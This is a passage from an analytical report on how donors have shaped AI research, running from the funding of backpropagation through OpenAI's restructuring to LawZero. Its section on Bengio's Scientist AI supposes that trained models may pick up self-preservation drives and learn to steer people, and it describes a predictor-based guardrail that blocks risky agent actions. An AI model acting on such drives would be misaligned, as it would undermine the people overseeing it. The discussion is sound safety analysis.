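By the 1970s researchers were citing work on neural networks much less often than work on symbolic AI, partly because nobody had a reliable way to train networks with more than two layers. A network with only input and output units can't learn even the "exclusive or" rule, which is to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a layer of hidden units between them makes this possible, but then somebody has to work out what the hidden units should do.

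Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave a solution that is still used to train AI systems. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, multiplying each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through. It then passes the total, called net, through a smooth function f to get its own output o. During training, the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j changes by

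Δw_ji = η × δ_j × o_i

Here η sets the size of the step and δ_j is the error signal of unit j. For an output unit, the error signal is the gap between the target t and the actual output, multiplied by the slope of f:

δ_j = (t_j − o_j) × f′(net_j)

A hidden unit has no target. Its error signal is calculated from those of the units k that it feeds into:

δ_j = f′(net_j) × Σ_k δ_k × w_kj

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and 2, and their error signals are 0.2 and −0.1. Multiplying each error signal by its weight and adding the results gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the hidden unit's output should be slightly lower, although nobody specified what it should be. The method is called backpropagation because it repeats this calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input, to find a correction for every weight.

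#### Who paid for it

The Sloan Foundation helped bring the inventors together. In the late 1970s Don Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, used Sloan money to recruit young researchers from several disciplines. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left academia for a time after writing his thesis. Hinton told the Golden Goose Award that accepting the university's offer was one of the best decisions he ever made. In San Diego he joined the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who were trying to model how people perceive words.

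The System Development Foundation was the next donor. In the 1980s its director of programs, Charles Smith, telephoned Hinton, who didn't know him, and said he wanted to fund research that would either fail or take a long time to work. Hinton received $350,000, according to a profile of him in The Chronicle of Higher Education quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015).

If that figure is right, Hinton's share of the foundation's grants was small, at about 1 percent. SNAC's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)* reports that the foundation gave more than $11 million in its first year and committed $25 million over the next five. Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* lists eight areas the foundation supported, including robotics, neuroscience and computer music. The foundation planned from the start to spend all its money and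 close, because its trustees thought this would have more effect than spreading the grants over a longer period. It stopped encouraging new proposals in 1984 and closed in June 1988.

The trustees wanted to pay for important work that other funders seemed unlikely to support. Neural networks only partly fit that description. The 1985 report on backpropagation acknowledges both the foundation and a contract with the Office of Naval Research. Derthick (1984), who studied another kind of neural network that Hinton was developing, had a Navy fellowship as well as a grant from the foundation.

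Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* notes that the US National Science Foundation had been supporting Rumelhart and McClelland since the late 1970s. By the late 1980s even DARPA was interested. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency was about to offer two-year grants for neural networks, after a study it had commissioned from an MIT laboratory.

Writers tend to emphasise the funders they care about. The Golden Goose Award honours research that the US government paid for, and its account of the 1980s names the Navy but identifies the donor only as "a private foundation". Philanthropy Roundtable's account of Dartmouth emphasises the private donor instead. Together, the accounts suggest that donors and the government backed many of the same people at about the same time, which makes it hard to argue that either was indispensable.

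The algorithm would almost certainly have appeared without the foundation. Rumelhart and colleagues say that Parker had independently derived a similar rule and that Yann Le Cun had studied a roughly similar one. Both published in 1985. Three groups arrived at much the same idea in one year, so a donor to one of them can hardly have brought it forward by much.

#### The Canadian programme

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 and became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which connects researchers at different universities and pays for some of their time and meetings. He directed CIFAR's programme on neural computation and adaptive perception from 2004 to 2013. Its members included Le Cun and Yoshua Bengio, with whom Hinton later shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

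Published figures for the programme's budget differ. CIFAR receives money from Canadian governments as well as private donors, so donors can't claim all the credit for the programme. Hinton also already had a job when CIFAR began supporting him. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) shows that he had been a professor at Toronto since 2001, after three years setting up a neuroscience unit in London funded by another charity, the Gatsby Foundation. The programme probably helped most by keeping a scattered group in touch and making an unfashionable subject look respectable to students.

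#### Chips and data

Backpropagation disappointed its inventors at first. "We thought it would solve everything," Hinton told the Golden Goose Award. The computers of the 1980s were too slow for large networks, and small networks trained on little data could not do much that was useful. Hinton and others spent years looking for alternatives. In 2012 he and two students returned to backpropagation, using a large set of images and Nvidia graphics chips that could do many calculations at once. Their network misclassified about 15 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent for other systems.

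The method needed computing power and data that took 27 years to become available. No foundation could have bought them in 1985, and the companies that eventually supplied them did so for other reasons. Nvidia was selling graphics chips for video games, and the growth of the internet had made it easy to collect millions of pictures. The science was far from ready when donors entered the field, but the field still succeeded because the researchers needed little money while they waited.

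The field might have chosen neural networks even without these donors. Researchers were already turning towards methods that learn from data, and according to another column in Communications of the ACM, neural networks did not start that shift. The chips and the data would have been available to anyone by 2012, and the algorithm had been in print for decades, so someone would presumably have used them to try a large network before long.

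But this would have taken people who knew how to train such networks, and there were few of them. If the Canadian group had broken up in 2004, the breakthrough might have come two to five years later than it did, though this is a guess. In that case, the donors' contribution would be another example of hastening. The money was still well spent, because the sums were so small.

### OpenAI as a donor project

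OpenAI was a much more deliberate attempt to steer AI. Its founders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to earn a return for investors, and they planned to share their research openly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy estimates that donors gave OpenAI about $137 million over its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk. The total is almost the same as the amount MAPS raised for MDMA therapy.

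Being a nonprofit helped OpenAI recruit. Many leading researchers worried that uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival. Brockman offered jobs to ten of them at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The donors' money therefore bought expertise at well below its market price.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building human-level AI first.

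In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit's board was in charge of the company. Altman argued that advanced research required more money than donors would give. According to the Chronicle, OpenAI also wanted to release a highly competitive product.

Altman's cost argument was a forecast when he made it. Donations had averaged about $34 million a year, enough to train GPT-3 several times over, though this comparison excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Training costs then rose more than twentyfold in five years, and donors could not have kept up for long. Altman was right about where costs were heading, at least for a laboratory that wanted to build the largest models. A laboratory could have afforded to stay small, but it would have given up the lead.

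OpenAI abandoned openness first among its original aims when it released GPT-3 without publishing the code. The nonprofit's role shrank further in October 2025, when the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company's shares and the power to appoint its directors, and now makes its own grants.

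This had happened before, on a smaller scale, to the foundation that funded Hinton. The System Development Corporation began in the 1950s as a nonprofit that wrote software for the Air Force. In 1969 it became a commercial company, and the old nonprofit became a foundation that owned most of the shares. The tax authorities and California's attorney general questioned the change because public contracts had built the business, so the foundation agreed to pay the US Treasury $4 million, half the company's value at the time. Competitors complained that the company had never had to bid for those contracts. The foundation could not start making regular grants until it sold its controlling stake to the Burroughs Corporation in December 1980.

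System Development Corporation and OpenAI both began as nonprofits and became businesses, and each change left a foundation with money to give away. That money partly compensates the public, but it doesn't preserve the original purpose. After the sale, the System Development Foundation had no say in what its old company built. The OpenAI Foundation still has a say, but it now also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

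### Did gifts for safety speed up the race?

The most serious criticism of OpenAI's donors is that they helped start the race they feared. They funded the laboratory before it had anything to sell, and its stated concern for safety attracted researchers who might not have joined an ordinary start-up. OpenAI then showed that larger language models worked better and that people would pay for them, which led other companies to invest more. Some employees left to found Anthropic, which became another leading competitor.

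Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway. Google had more money, chips and researchers, and in 2017 its staff had published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. They argue that if powerful AI was inevitable, it was better to have people who worried about safety among the leading developers, where they could study the newest systems and influence the rest of the industry.

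This is a good reply to the claim that donors caused the race, but a weaker one to the claim that they hastened it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a comparable chatbot that it had not made widely available. Google's profitable search business gave it reasons to wait, and OpenAI's success removed them. The reply also limits the credit that donors can claim, because if OpenAI made little difference to how AI developed, its concern for safety is unlikely to have made a large difference.

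Whether the gifts helped on balance depends on how much safety work they added and how much time they cost. Suppose 100 people are working on AI safety, and dangerously powerful systems are ten years away. A donor funds a new laboratory that hires more safety researchers but also brings those systems closer:

| | Safety researchers | Years available | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new laboratory | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
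| Laboratory adds 10, costs one year | 110 | 9 | 990 |
| Laboratory adds 20, costs one year | 120 | 9 | 1,080 |
| Laboratory adds 20, costs two years | 120 | 8 | 960 |

In this example, the result changes from good to bad if the laboratory makes the field lose two years of research instead of one. The numbers are invented, and the example treats every year of research as equally useful. Work on the most advanced systems may be worth more than work on older ones, which favours the laboratory. But if the field is growing, the years lost at the end are the ones with the most researchers, which counts against the laboratory. Nobody has good figures for OpenAI. The gifts seem likely to have brought commercial chatbots forward, perhaps by a year or two, but it is much less clear how much safety research they added that would not have happened elsewhere.

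The charge applies less to donors who paid for safety research outside the companies. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and Open Philanthropy began making grants for research on those risks. This research can also make AI more useful, and therefore more profitable, but it does not create another competitor.

### Two laboratories that stayed nonprofit

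The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the closest comparison to OpenAI. Paul Allen founded it in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, with a similar mission, and later endowed it with $125 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the two laboratories' funding as comparable. Ai2 has remained a nonprofit and still releases open alternatives to commercial chatbots, but it has increasingly turned to work with little commercial value. It offers a free chatbot trained on millions of scientific papers. Its wildlife-tracking system, EarthRanger, helped conservationists identify the first documented case of bird flu in a wild cougar.

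Ai2 kept its donor's purpose. OpenAI kept much less of its own, but its effect on what the industry builds was enormous, and much greater than Ai2's. Two laboratories are too few to show that donors must always choose between purpose and influence, and these two differed in their leaders and research as well as their legal form. But it's difficult to see how Ai2 could have matched OpenAI's influence without also raising billions from investors, who would have expected something in return.

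EleutherAI began after OpenAI released GPT-3 without its code, when Stella Biderman and other researchers and hobbyists in an online chat group decided to build an open version. Biderman thought a model's developers should not control who could study its flaws. The group became a formal nonprofit in early 2023, with support from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, and from two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

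A venture capitalist once promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status, but it refused. It now studies how AI systems reach their decisions and maintains training resources that even government agencies use. Its influence comes partly from hundreds of volunteers, who let it do more with its small budget than a company could.

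OpenAI's change in structure has made this kind of project harder to fund. Biderman says that foundations often ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" The question is sensible, but a small nonprofit then has to answer for what a much larger one did. Donors could attach conditions to their grants, such as publishing the code, but a laboratory that can replace its donors with investors may stop applying.

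### What lasts after companies arrive

Companies usually hire the researchers first. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, the same year his directorship of the Canadian programme ended, and he worked at Google half-time for the next ten years. This did no harm to neural networks, because Google wanted to develop them too, but it would have been a serious loss for a donor whose aims Google did not share.

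Neural networks are the clearest case of a donor-backed direction in AI that lasted. Donors supported them before they were very profitable, and companies such as Google adopted them when they began to work better than the alternatives and needed no persuasion to keep using them. OpenAI's donors wanted a laboratory that published its work and avoided a race. Both aims became harder to maintain as the technology improved, because publishing the code for a valuable model helps competitors, and slowing down gives them time to catch up.

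The history of AI gives some support to the view that donors should work where companies see no profit, but it also shows the weakness of that advice. Neural networks were unprofitable in 1985 because they didn't work yet, whereas openness is unprofitable because it gives away something valuable, and the loss grows as the technology improves. A donor who treats the two as the same kind of neglect will expect companies to take over open work that they have strong reasons to abandon.

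Rules that bind an organisation can slow this process. OpenAI's nonprofit board stayed formally in charge for years after investors arrived, and California's attorney general could still question the conversion. But by 2019 the donors could not withdraw the money they had given, and OpenAI no longer depended on them for more. McCormick, by contrast, paid Pincus month by month and could have stopped at any time.

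Most large gifts of that period were not meant to control AI's direction. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing, about two and a half times what OpenAI received in donations over four years. Such a gift pays to train more people, who can then go wherever the best jobs are. By comparison, a joint initiative at MIT and Harvard on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million by 2017.

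Many foundations now encourage the charities they support to adopt AI companies' tools. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told the Chronicle that this is "the wrong thing right now" and that foundations should pay for safety tests instead. A foundation that pays for charities to use these products adds slightly to demand for whatever the companies have already decided to build.

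## Whether AI development meets the conditions

The pill and the Green Revolution met all six conditions, and each of the four failed projects clearly lacked at least two. AI is too broad to score as a single technology. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general models, which can attempt almost any task people can put into words. A donor could try to change those models or back a narrower line of work. Three such lines now attract donors: augmentation tools, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and non-agentic designs, which answer questions but don't pursue goals or act on their own.

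| Line of work | Neglect | Readiness | Affordable decisive step | Large adopter | Lead time | Self-sustaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Augmentation tools | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Non-agentic designs | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Too early to tell |

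These scores are for late 2026 and are as debatable as those for the historical cases. No line gets a full yes on both neglect and readiness, probably because companies usually pay for work once it is ready to become a product. They tend to leave donors unfinished science or tools with no obvious buyer.

### Four current bets

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years, has so far funded mostly policy research, journalism and public education. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports a first round of $8 million. At least nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies how to hold AI's makers accountable, and the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists report on AI. Another $3 million went to a programme that will hold community discussions about AI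 in libraries. The $8 million was 1.6 percent of the total commitment, though the foundations may also be counting grants they make separately toward that total.

In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for another $10 million. One of its aims is for AI "to enhance, rather than replace, how people work", which is close to Acemoglu's alternative to automation. Projects that rely on AI models get priority if they use ones that anyone can download. Applications closed on 21 October 2026, so this money has not had time to produce anything.

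The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of the Future of Life Institute, pays people to build prototypes. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and developers $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks in 2025 on tools that help people reason and coordinate. Twenty fellows at those rates would cost at most $1 million. The foundation thought the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk". The results so far are more modest. Several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, but it was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research nonprofit.

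Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research. In 2025 it announced a $10 million AI safety science programme with 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). For 2026, it offered larger grants of up to $5 million over one to three years. In October it gave $10 million for research on AI and the humanities and named 28 fellows in its AI2050 programme, 22 of them early in their careers, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

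LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, is the biggest of these bets on a single design. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with a staff of 15. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reported that it had nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August, a Gates Foundation grant had helped take the total past $35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

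Canada and Germany then offered LawZero much more. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) gives the sum as C$300 million, a little over US$200 million, although LawZero (2026) described it as "up to" that amount. The laboratory will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it has published theory but plans to demonstrate its first working products only in 2027.

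The field is small enough for the same people to have several roles. Bengio advises the Alignment Project, a research initiative that Schmidt Sciences has joined, and Schmidt Sciences also funds his research. This overlap makes it harder for foundations to act as checks on one another, the role hoped for in the response to Reich in Boston Review.

### What companies already pay for

General models are the opposite of neglected, since several of the world's richest companies are competing to build them.

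Interpretability is less crowded, but companies haven't refused to fund it as Searle refused to fund the pill. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have researchers working on it, partly because a developer who can see why a model fails has a better chance of fixing it. Companies also pay outsiders to study safety more generally. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into the AI Safety Fund alongside donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller company, offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

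Schmidt Sciences called AI safety science underfunded in 2025, and it may still be. But donors probably add the most by funding research that companies have a reason to avoid. A company will pay for a method that makes its model more reliable, but it has less reason to pay for an outside test that might show customers the model is untrustworthy.

Augmentation tools also differ in whether anyone will pay for them. Companies sell assistants to programmers, lawyers and office workers. A tool that helps two sides of a planning dispute agree on terms might benefit everyone in the town, but nobody in particular would pay for it. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* is another donor-style call for this sort of work, with grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It includes AI that makes forecasts more accurate, some of which investors and insurers would also pay for.

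Non-agentic designs are the most neglected of the three lines. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) suggests that investors will fund an unorthodox design if it might do more than existing ones. LeCun wants to build AI that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT, and his company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. That is almost 30 times what LawZero had raised from donors after a similar time. Investors' dislike of unorthodox ideas therefore doesn't seem to explain the neglect. A likelier reason is that LawZero's design does less than existing ones, since it deliberately gives up acting on a user's behalf.

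LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia, which also invested in LeCun's company, had donated computing resources. Like the free pills that Searle gave Pincus, the gift keeps the company in touch with the project at little cost.

This neglect may not last. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will reach $21 billion by 2035. Market researchers' forecasts deserve little weight, but if this one is even half right, companies will want to sell what LawZero is building. LawZero's donors would then have sped up the product's development, as McCormick did with the pill.

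### How ready the science is

Augmentation tools need the least new science. General models can already summarise arguments, look for evidence and make forecasts, so what remains is mostly design and testing. One obstacle, according to the comment on Forethought's newsletter, is that people may not trust a model to be free of subtle bias. The commenter expects to find out whether this is a problem partly by trying the tools, and to fix problems by switching to newer models or changing the instructions.

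Interpretability is further from completion. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares current AI development to alchemy. Its research questions are basic, such as when a model behaves as if it had something like beliefs or goals, and when the reasoning it writes out matches how it reached its answer. Interpretability is in a similar position to molecular biology in the 1930s, so a donor as patient as Weaver could still succeed.

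#### The design behind LawZero

Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, is mainly a theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) responds to two risks in how companies train chatbots. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which may teach it human drives such as self-preservation. It then learns to give answers that people reward, which may teach it to steer those people. Scientist AI's central part is a predictor that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

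Its training data keep claims separate from facts. If a website claims that a pill cures baldness, the data record that the website made this claim, and whether the pill works remains an open question. The predictor then learns to approximate

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is a statement, x is the context and D is all the data. The right-hand side is the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner, starting from the same assumptions, would assign to y after taking all of D into account. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody acts on its answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that training therefore doesn't push it to favor one outcome over another.

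The predictor could then act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent does something, the predictor estimates how much this would raise the chance of harm, and the software blocks the action if

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it doesn't) > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the agent does nothing and 1 in 100 if it acts. The log-odds rise from −6.9 to −4.6, a difference of 2.3. Setting α to 2 would block the action, while setting it to 3 would allow it.

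Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, such as one that has learned to call harmful actions safe. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this and that training does not directly select for them.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on how independent the predictor's errors are. Suppose a disaster requires the same kind of mistake on 20 questions, with a 1 in 10 chance of each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. If a single faulty concept inside the model causes all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. The proof doesn't show which case a real system would resemble.

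Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it measures danger by what the data would lead a good reasoner to expect, so it could miss a hazard that left no trace in the data. People could also put the predictor inside an agent. The most important limit for readiness is that the method needs software to separate claims from facts across an enormous range of sources, and they describe what this software must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's donors are funding an earlier stage of development than McCormick did when she paid to test a hormone that chemists had already made.

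### What a donor can afford

Fortune's October 2026 figures for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion for the year, or about $84 million an hour. Humanity AI's $100 million a year would cover roughly 70 minutes of that spending.

This comparison is useful to anyone considering building a rival general model, but misleading for narrower lines of research. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power, which the companies would need for almost any kind of AI, and much of it serves existing customers. McCormick's spending should be compared with what others were spending to turn hormones into contraceptives, which was next to nothing, rather than with the size of the drug industry's factories. Similarly, LawZero's budget should be compared with other spending on non-agentic designs, and it is probably a large share of that total.

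The narrower comparison holds only while LawZero's work stays small. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' models, but that the laboratory might eventually build its own model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude. Donors and two governments can plausibly pay for the tool, but building a model would bring LawZero back into competition with the $740 billion.

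Even the smaller plan could become expensive. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, and Sam Ramadori, its executive director, can imagine it growing to well over 300 in the coming years. Its first $30 million, spread over 18 months, came to $20 million a year. If that is roughly what 40 people and their computing cost, 300 people would cost $150 million a year, and the whole Canadian and German commitment would last less than 18 months.

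Donors can afford different steps in the other two lines. A few hundred thousand dollars can take an augmentation tool from an idea to something people can try. In interpretability, donors can pay for a discovery, but only the AI companies can build it into their own models. Donors with shares in those companies may soon have far more to give. That would let donors pay for more in every line, but they still couldn't build interpretability discoveries into the companies' models themselves.

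#### Do AI agents make small teams cheaper?

Capable AI agents ought to help donors, because a small team could write software that used to need a large one. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. In research that MIT Sloan reported on in September, however, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

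A 30 percent gain is like adding three developers to a team of ten. It would make a small grant go further, but not far enough for a nonprofit to do the work of a large company. The missing downloads matter more to donors, because a tool can't influence the direction of a technology if nobody uses it.

Agents also cost money, and richer laboratories can buy more of them. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, each researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days, and a staff of 40 would use $24 million worth a year, more than LawZero's first-year budget.

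Whether this matters depends on what the donor wants. Cheaper software helps a donor finish a fixed job, such as building a working guardrail, even when rivals benefit more. If the donor wants to stay ahead of companies, agents probably make the donor's position worse.

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its chatbot had cost only about $6 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that this was within reach of some nonprofits but twice EleutherAI's annual budget. The full cost of such a model is higher, because a training run also needs experienced people and many earlier experiments.

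### Less time than the precedents had

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for experimental biology from 1933 to 1951. Its programme in Mexico began in 1943, but Indian farmers didn't plant the resulting wheat on a large scale until more than twenty years later. Even the contraceptive pill took seven years. AI changes much faster. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 46 percent of the time in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. A three-year study of one model's inner workings will probably finish after several newer models have replaced it.

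Donors add to the problem by moving slowly. McCormick wrote her first cheque at the end of a meeting, but Humanity AI, which launched in October 2025, took seven months to announce its first pooled grants and a year to close its first open call.

Donors who fund augmentation tools may have almost no lead time over companies. If a donor-funded tool becomes popular, the makers of general models can add the same feature to products people already use. AI companies already work on interpretability.

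Non-agentic designs are a harder case, because no large company seems to be racing LawZero to the same product. The danger is that businesses will organise their work around agents before an alternative exists. The hearing-aid example shows why delay matters more when progress is fast. When each year's research improved a design by 10 percent, waiting one year raised the top-up that researchers needed from 100 to 120 percent. When the yearly improvement was 50 percent, the same delay raised it from 100 to 200 percent. However, a push that started on time would last only two years in the faster field, compared with eight in the slower one. Rapid progress therefore favours a short, early and expensive effort over the patient giving that Gilliam admires.

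Lead time matters less to a donor who doesn't need the organization it funds to beat its competitors. Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero's staff would still celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product. A company that copied the guardrail would achieve the donors' aim even though it would take LawZero's customers.

### Who would spread a donor's design

Canada and Germany's promised support for LawZero looks like the government funding that took over from foundations in the Green Revolution. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support the laboratory. The two governments made a joint commitment about 15 months after LawZero's launch, whereas the rice institute waited nine years for general support from USAID. They promised about six times what LawZero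 had raised from donors by August 2025.

But paying for research isn't the same as adopting the result. India bought 18,000 tons of seed, and farmers planted it. The equivalent here would be a government that ran the guardrail on its own AI systems, or required companies to use something like it.

Canada also has its own reasons to help. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and some of the money will go towards computing infrastructure in Canada. That aim is compatible with Bengio's, but a successful Canadian laboratory would satisfy it even if the design did not change what American companies build. Mexico's government similarly spread the wheat that suited its plans and did little for peasants' maize. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but it may now depend on governments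 for most of its money.

Companies are the other possible adopters. Saine mentioned Cohere, a Toronto AI company valued at US$6.8 billion, as a potential partner. Patriquin also reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If insurers offered cheaper cover to businesses that used an independent guardrail, those businesses would have a financial reason to buy one, even if they weren't concerned about humanity's future.

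Customers would still reject a guardrail that raised too many false alarms. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 actions by an agent is harmful, and the guardrail stops 99 percent of harmful actions but also 1 percent of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions it would intervene about 101 times, and only one intervention would be justified. Most customers would soon switch it off. If it stopped only 1 in 10,000 harmless actions, about half of its interventions would be justified, which a bank or hospital might accept.

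Interpretability already has adopters, because the companies that own the models could use a good method the week it appeared. But they would choose the parts that help them sell better models, and a government or auditor would probably have to ask for the rest. Newspapers, courts and public agencies could adopt augmentation tools, but few of them could reach as many people as a chatbot company that offered the same tool.

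### When the next model comes out

A specialised tool can become obsolete within months. Suppose a donor pays for a forecasting model that beats every general model in the spring. If a general model released that autumn forecasts just as well, users have little reason to keep the specialised one, and the donor's money has improved forecasts for only about six months.

Developers can avoid some of this by building tools that run on whichever general model is best, so that each new release improves the tool. Everything around the model lasts from one release to the next, such as a public record of past forecasts, a well-tested procedure or a group of people who have learned to use the tool. These are also harder for a large company to copy than software. But the developers depend on a supplier who can raise prices or become a competitor.

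The history of rice is encouraging because it shows that the direction a donor sets can outlast the donor's particular product. Farmers replaced IR8 with better varieties, but those varieties kept the short stem. This took constant work by breeders, whom governments later paid through the CGIAR. A twelve-week fellowship has no similar way to continue its work unless somebody arranges one.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice between a product and a method. A description of how one model works internally loses much of its value when the developer retires that model. A technique that works on many models would be more like the ultracentrifuge, which biologists could use on any protein. Schmidt Sciences asks applicants which interventions continue to work as systems become more capable. The answer will determine how much of today's research is still useful in five years.

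If agents learn to do things that a guardrail's predictor doesn't understand, its estimates of harm become unreliable, so LawZero or somebody else would have to keep retraining it. Selling the guardrail could pay for the retraining, but it would also expose LawZero to some of the pressures that changed OpenAI, because customers might prefer a guardrail that blocked less.

### The best case that AI fits the precedents

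Without outspending an industry, each successful donor paid for a small piece of work that richer organisations had declined to do, and those organisations later paid to spread it. A guardrail for AI agents could spread the same way. Companies want to sell agents, but customers and insurers are nervous about them, and an independent check might make agents easier to sell. OpenAI's donors asked for openness, which meant giving up profit, but a donor who paid for the first convincing guardrail wouldn't be asking anyone to do that.

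Donors can also afford the work. LawZero got two governments interested with about $35 million from donors, roughly one and a half times what McCormick gave, in today's money. The science is unfinished, as molecular biology was when Weaver began. Because general models are cheap, a donor can now test dozens of augmentation tools for the price of one large research grant. This is closer to Pincus's screening of hormones than to One Laptop per Child's commitment to a single machine.

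### The best case that it does not

In the precedents, the organisations with money had misjudged the opportunity or had unrelated reasons to avoid it. Searle's executives couldn't imagine healthy women taking a daily pill, and USAID was protecting American rice exports. AI companies are less likely to miss a good idea in their own field, because they employ many of its best researchers and can see how their models fail. If a guardrail or an interpretability method is valuable to them, they will probably build it themselves, and the donor will have hastened it by a year or two. They have no reason to adopt one that isn't valuable to them.

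The exception is work that is valuable to everyone except the companies, such as an honest outside check on their products, and donors could make a lasting difference by funding it. But such a check needs an adopter with power over the companies, which means a regulator, an insurer or a very large customer. The foundations' crop breeders could give seed directly to any farmer who came for it, but LawZero can't install a guardrail on another organization's agent.

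This objection seems decisive for general models, where donors lack both the money and the time. It is weaker for the narrower lines, because companies don't always act on what they know, and customers may demand checks that the companies would not have chosen. Augmentation tools are the most likely of the three lines to succeed, but many of them would probably have appeared anyway. A non-agentic design would change the direction of AI much more, but it is also the most likely to fail. LawZero's demonstrations in 2027 should give the first real evidence on this, especially if a company that sells agents runs the guardrail on its own products and keeps it switched on.

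## Donors whose wealth comes from AI

The richest potential donors in AI now own parts of the companies whose products other donors want to change. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit arm with about a quarter of the company's shares, and a year later Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new fund. By contrast, the Rockefeller and Ford foundations owned no part of the rice business, and Katharine McCormick, whose husband's family made farm machinery, had no money in contraceptives. Most donors to AI have also been outsiders, and small compared with the companies.

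### The OpenAI Foundation

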